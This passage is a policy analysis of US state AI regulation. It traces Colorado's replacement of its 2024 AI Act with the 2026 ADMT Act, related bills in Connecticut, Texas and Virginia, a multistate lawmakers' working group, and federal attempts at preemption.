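Efforts to amend the Act stalled in the regular 2025 session and again in a special session that Polis called that August. Shortly before the special session ended, the Act's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, proposed moving the start date to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Polis then brought together industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a new framework, while a federal lawsuit and a December 2025 executive order added pressure. He signed the resulting Colorado ADMT Act on 14 May 2026.

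The new law repeals the old one only from 1 January 2027, so the Colorado AI Act remained on the books after 30 June, but it had no practical force. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reported that a federal court had blocked enforcement on 27 April, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that Attorney General Phillip Weiser had confirmed he would not enforce the Act that summer. Rice and colleagues had suggested in the July brief that the Act could become the first comprehensive AI law in effect anywhere in the world, ahead of the European Union's, but it did not.

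| | Colorado AI Act | Colorado ADMT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI output assists in a consequential decision and could alter it | Output is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects its outcome |
| Discrimination duty | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Assessments | Risk program, annual impact assessment and annual review | None |
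| Notice before the decision | Normally given directly to the person | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, with no fixed deadline | A description of the decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with a defense for companies that cure their own violations | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to cure, until 2030 |
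| Liability for discrimination | Left to existing law | Developer and deployer share liability according to fault |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Under the new law, the rejected applicant might see only a link on the careers page beforehand. Within 30 days of the rejection, the employer must explain the tool's role and how to request more information, including the tool's name, its developer and the sources of the data. The employer no longer has to give its principal reasons for the rejection. The applicant is better off in one respect, because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines meaningful human review, which the old Act did not. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the underlying evidence and may not simply defer to the ranking.

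The employer and vendor also cannot use a contract to shift liability for their own discriminatory acts. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* argues that this may lead companies to keep testing their systems, even though the law no longer requires it. That is plausible for large vendors with many customers, but a small employer that faces few lawsuits has much less reason to keep testing.

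Goodwin also suggests that the new trigger may be lower than "substantial factor", because the output only has to be a "non-de minimis" factor. But the definition also requires the output to affect the outcome, whereas under the old Act it only had to be capable of doing so. The résumé tool should meet either test, since the new law lists ranking as one way to affect an outcome. For less obvious cases, much depends on the attorney general's rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to a draft presumption about when software materially influences a decision, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

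The July brief had flagged many of the provisions that Colorado later changed. It reported industry's objections to the developers' duty to report discrimination, which the new law omits. It also predicted that companies would ask what "technically feasible" meant, and FPF asked in its post whether a lack of resources would count. The new wording, "commercially reasonable", lets employers raise cost as a reason to refuse a review. The new law also states that complying with it is no defense under other laws, which settles one of the brief's questions about civil rights.

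The new law also replaces the unclear health care exemption. The signed text exempts HIPAA-covered organizations from most of the law, except in employment decisions, but requires them to give patients a few notices. This looks broader than the old exemption, which covered only certain AI recommendations, although Goodwin describes the new one as narrower. Small firms have lost their exemption, but this affects them little because the duties it lifted no longer apply to anyone.

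## How AI bills spread between states and met federal opposition

The Colorado AI Act grew out of joint drafting with Connecticut. In the summer of 2023, lawmakers from nearly thirty states joined an AI working group led by Connecticut Senator James Maroney and facilitated by FPF. According to the law blog Byte Back, the group met seven times to hear from experts and coordinate the states' approaches. Maroney and Colorado's Robert Rodriguez then worked on their bills together and sent a first draft to interested parties before either state's 2024 session opened.

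Maroney filed Connecticut's SB 2 in early February and revised it several times in response to comments. On 10 April Rodriguez filed a bill that largely tracked the latest version of SB 2, with some changes, such as letting Colorado's attorney general write rules. Colorado also adopted the term "substantial factor", which Rice and colleagues note first appeared in SB 2. Colorado's legislators then cut a section on general-purpose models and removed criminal justice and essential goods from the list of consequential decisions.

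The Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 by 24 votes to 12 on 24 April, with Republicans opposed, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024). The House never voted on it, because Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. The Connecticut and Colorado sessions both ended on 8 May, the day Colorado's legislature passed its version.

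Lazzaro (2024) reported the governor's reasons in *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out*. The governor feared that AI startups would choose Georgia or Texas, and he did not want Connecticut to act first. He said governors should act "as a collective" if Washington would not lead. Maroney's group was already trying to act collectively, but its members were legislators, who could not promise that their governors would sign anything.

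Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues (2024) reported in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* that the Consumer Technology Association ran advertisements against Maroney's bill, while the Colorado AFL-CIO, a labor federation, opposed Rodriguez's because it relied on companies to report their own discrimination. Maroney cited the industry's spending against the legislation to rebut articles that accused him of promoting "industry-written bills". The spending shows that part of the industry opposed the bill, but other companies may have helped to shape it.

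### FPF's part in the working group

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) described its role as administrative. According to its *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, a bipartisan steering committee of lawmakers chose the topics, and FPF helped find speakers. Some sessions included outside experts, while others were only for lawmakers and their staff. Participants could not reveal who had said what, and FPF's corporate members took part only if the committee invited them as experts.

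In October 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced that the group had grown to more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states. Maroney chaired the steering committee, which also included Rodriguez, Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and Michelle Maldonado of Virginia. All four sponsored or championed AI bills in their states.

FPF said the group did not aim to advance particular bills, although members might release models of their own. In an open letter that December, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, about sixty lawmakers from 32 states promised draft models by early January. Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025) invited comments on two drafts: a "High-Risk AI" framework based on Maroney's and Rodriguez's work, and Capriglione's Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA). In its presentation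 to the group that week, EPIC (2025) asked for an outright ban on algorithmic discrimination and a right for individuals to sue.

Free-market critics doubted that FPF was neutral. In January 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, challenged FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about FPF's role, according to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*. The policy writer Dean Ball made a more detailed case the next month in *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He pointed out that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced a similar bill, often with identical language, and that FPF staff had written broadly supportive articles about the bills. Ball conceded that nobody could say who had "led" the effort but found it hard to believe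 that FPF had been "an entirely neutral facilitator".

In April the Senate Commerce Committee, under Senator Ted Cruz, went further and called the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) "a key player" in creating TRAIGA. Polonetsky had already denied this in February, when FPF withdrew from the working group. He wrote on FPF's site that it had no role in the Texas bill and that Capriglione had worked on the bill with the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation. But Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University had told Hendrix that the bill came out of the working group. Both accounts could be true, since Capriglione could have drawn on his colleagues' drafts without help from FPF staff.

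Ball gives strong evidence that legislators coordinated, which they openly acknowledged, but not that FPF wrote their bills. FPF's description of itself as a neutral host is incomplete. In their September 2024 report, Rice and colleagues, including Lamont, wrote that FPF had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals" as well as helping to convene the group. They thanked Maroney and staff from Workday, Consumer Reports and other organizations for reviewing the report. FPF also helped find the experts whom lawmakers heard. Because the meetings were closed, it is hard for outsiders to judge how much influence this gave FPF. Cruz complained in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee that FPF would not name any members outside the steering committee.

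### How the 2024 report sorted the bills

In the September report, Rice and colleagues reviewed bills from 2023 and 2024 and found that the most common type regulated AI according to the decisions it influenced, an approach they called "Governance of AI in Consequential Decisions". At least seven proposals in 2024 used the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system", including those in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia. At least ten used a version of California's term "automated decision tool". Bills of this type generally defined which decisions they covered, addressed discrimination, gave developers and deployers separate duties, created rights for individuals and left enforcement to the attorney general. Some states applied similar ideas to a single sector, such as employment in Illinois and health care in Georgia.

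Other bills targeted particular technologies. Those on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, mostly required disclosure. Utah's 2024 law, for example, required businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with such a system. Bills on frontier models, the largest general-purpose systems, focused on safety. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and be able to shut a model down. It identified the most powerful models using a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, although critics argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk.

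The report ended by describing "a collaborative push for an interoperable framework". State laws could differ under such a framework but would share definitions and principles, so the vendor of a résumé-ranking tool could prepare much the same documentation for each state. Most of the states used the same international definition of an AI system, but they agreed much less on how far software had to influence a decision before the law applied.

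Lamont was more cautious that December, writing in his essay on the Future of Privacy Forum site that Colorado's law might serve as a template, but that further amendments and rulemaking could complicate efforts to harmonize state rules. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC made a similar point in the Hendrix interview, saying that other states would be copying Colorado's law while Colorado was still revising it.

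### What happened in Texas, Virginia and Connecticut

In the same interview, Lamont called the first version of TRAIGA perhaps "the closest to a comprehensive AI bill that we've seen in the states". It combined rules on automated decisions with a list of restricted uses that reminded him of the European Union's AI Act. It also proposed changes to the state's privacy law and a "sandbox" program to encourage innovation. Brennen thought the bill would test whether the working group could produce an AI counterpart to the Washington Privacy Act framework that Republican states would adopt too. He had already noticed opposition from the right.

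Lamont's description was soon out of date. On 14 March 2025 Capriglione introduced a new version, HB 149, which the R Street Institute said largely avoided the Colorado model. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June. The law prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. It keeps the sandbox and a short list of prohibited uses but does not require private companies to conduct Colorado-style impact assessments. Thierer still found the bill excessive when it passed, according to the R Street Institute's *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*.

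Virginia's legislature stayed closer to Colorado's approach. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line* described HB 2094 as the business-friendly counterpart of the Colorado AI Act. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025, arguing that it would burden startups and small firms without large compliance departments.

Virginia's bill also became part of the argument about European influence. Hyperdimensional compared its text with the EU's AI Act and found nearly identical exemptions, such as one for systems that "perform a narrow procedural task". CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next* called the similarities superficial and greatly outweighed by the differences. The matching phrases are good evidence that someone borrowed from the European text, but they come from a list of exemptions, so they narrowed the Virginia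 bill.

By that March, the R Street Institute counted similar bills pending in about a dozen states. Connecticut's Senate passed a new version 32 to 4 in May 2025, after supporters removed the most controversial sections (Craven, 2025, *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*). Another veto threat from Governor Ned Lamont stopped it in the House.

The governor finally signed a Connecticut AI law, SB 5, in late May 2026. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, describe a 74-page law that covers subjects from AI companions to whistleblowers at frontier developers. Its rules on automated decisions apply only to employment. They do not mention "algorithmic discrimination" or require risk assessments, but the law does bring automated decision tools under the state's existing ban on employment discrimination. The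 table, based on their comparison, shows what a job applicant could expect in the three states with such rules.

| | California | Colorado ADMT Act | Connecticut SB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opt-out | Employer offers this or an appeal, with exceptions | No | No usable right |
| Appeal | Employer offers this or an opt-out, with exceptions | Human review of an adverse decision | No |
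| Correction of personal data | Yes | After an adverse decision | After an adverse decision |
| Risk assessment by the employer | Yes | No | No |

A vendor could reuse some of its documentation across these states, but an employer would still need three different procedures for applicants. The states have kept more of the shared wording than of the shared duties. Connecticut's SB 5 defines a "substantial factor" in nearly the same terms as the 2024 Colorado act, and Connecticut enacted it in the same month that Colorado replaced that test.

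SB 5 also requires employers to tell applicants about their right to opt out of profiling under Connecticut's privacy law, but Marmor and colleagues point out that this right does not apply to employment. The 2024 Colorado act had a similar notice requirement, but it covered many kinds of decisions, including some where an opt-out existed. Connecticut's drafters probably kept the clause when they narrowed the law to employment.

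Lamont's warning about a moving template therefore held up better than the September report's hope for an interoperable framework. Other kinds of AI bills spread more successfully. In Future of Privacy Forum's *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions) for the U.S. Privacy and AI* (2025), Justine Gluck wrote that 2025 was the first year several states enacted laws explicitly about chatbots. In June 2026, Marmor and colleagues listed eight other states with laws comparable to Connecticut's rules on AI companions. The 2024 report had treated such technology-specific laws as the alternative to the main model.

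People other than Lamont wrote FPF's later reviews. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) covered that year's legislation in *The State of State AI*, and other FPF staff signed the individual parts of the December 2025 post.

Maroney also noticed the move toward narrower bills. Kelley Drye's *IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2026* (2026) reports his estimate that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills so far that year, and that only about 200 of them directly affected private businesses. His figures support Lamont's earlier warning about headline totals.

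### Preemption and the 2025 moratorium

When Congress preempts state law, it can set a floor, which lets states add stronger protections, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. According to Kelley Drye, Maroney thought state lawmakers would generally welcome a federal AI standard if it set a floor.

In January 2025, when Republicans had just taken control of both chambers of Congress, Lamont told Hendrix that they could pass a comprehensive law on privacy or AI that overrode state rules, but joked that "no one has ever gone broke betting against congressional action" on sweeping privacy legislation. In his December essay he had called the possibility "faint". He thought business groups might propose a national law modeled on Texas's privacy act, but saw little sign that Republican leaders would make one a priority.

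Lamont cited Michigan as an example of how privacy could become more partisan. After losing their House majority in November 2024, Democrats there rushed to pass a bill protecting reproductive health data before the session ended, partly because of concerns about the incoming Trump administration. The bill did not pass.

In the main federal challenge, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws even though Congress had not passed a federal law to replace them. Lamont had not described this approach. Thierer proposed such a pause to a House working group in April, in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025). In May the House Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium during a 26-hour session, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025).

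The House text would have let states keep passing AI laws but not enforce them. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that this would also affect privacy laws, including profiling opt-outs in seventeen states. A renter, for example, could still have asked a landlord not to use AI scoring software, but the state could not have penalized a landlord who ignored the request. Cantwell believed criminal laws on deepfakes would survive but civil remedies for victims might not.

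The Senate version, released on 5 June, would have required states to accept the ten-year moratorium to receive money from a federal broadband program. States would formally have had a choice, but refusing could have been costly for those with poor internet access.

Members of Maroney's working group organized against the House proposal. Maryland Senator Katie Fry Hester sought support from Republicans who had signed the December letter, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*. The US senators whom the outlet interviewed in May split largely along party lines, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Maroney welcomed the result in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). Lamont's essay and interview predate the moratorium, so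 they do not show what he thought of it.

### The executive order and the Colorado lawsuit

Supporters of a moratorium tried again during negotiations over the annual defense bill. In December 2025 President Trump instead signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". According to Rice and Gluck's Future of Privacy Forum post, the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and restricted funding for states whose laws conflicted with its principles. An executive order cannot repeal a state law on its own, so the administration still needed courts, funding conditions or Congress to achieve its aim.

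Rice and Gluck noted that the order explicitly targeted the Colorado AI Act but left unclear what else counted as an "AI law". A broad reading could include privacy rules on profiling and civil rights laws that mention AI. The order said that future federal legislation should leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety and on states' own use of AI. Chatbot laws were harder to classify because they could concern both child safety and AI governance. Rice and Gluck also warned that a pause could come without federal rules to fill the gap, which they called "a notable departure from traditional preemption".

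A federal lawsuit put more direct pressure on Colorado. A court order blocked the Colorado AI Act only 17 days before Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, but the order alone cannot explain the change because negotiations had begun earlier. Marmor and colleagues noted that Connecticut's SB 5 does not use "algorithmic discrimination", the term that drew legal opposition in Colorado, but they still thought the administration might sue to block the Connecticut law.

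By late 2026 Congress had not passed a general law to override state AI rules. Most of SB 5 took effect on 1 October, but its employment rules cover only systems that employers deploy on or after 1 October 2027. Colorado's replacement law and California's requirements for existing automated decision systems had not taken effect either.
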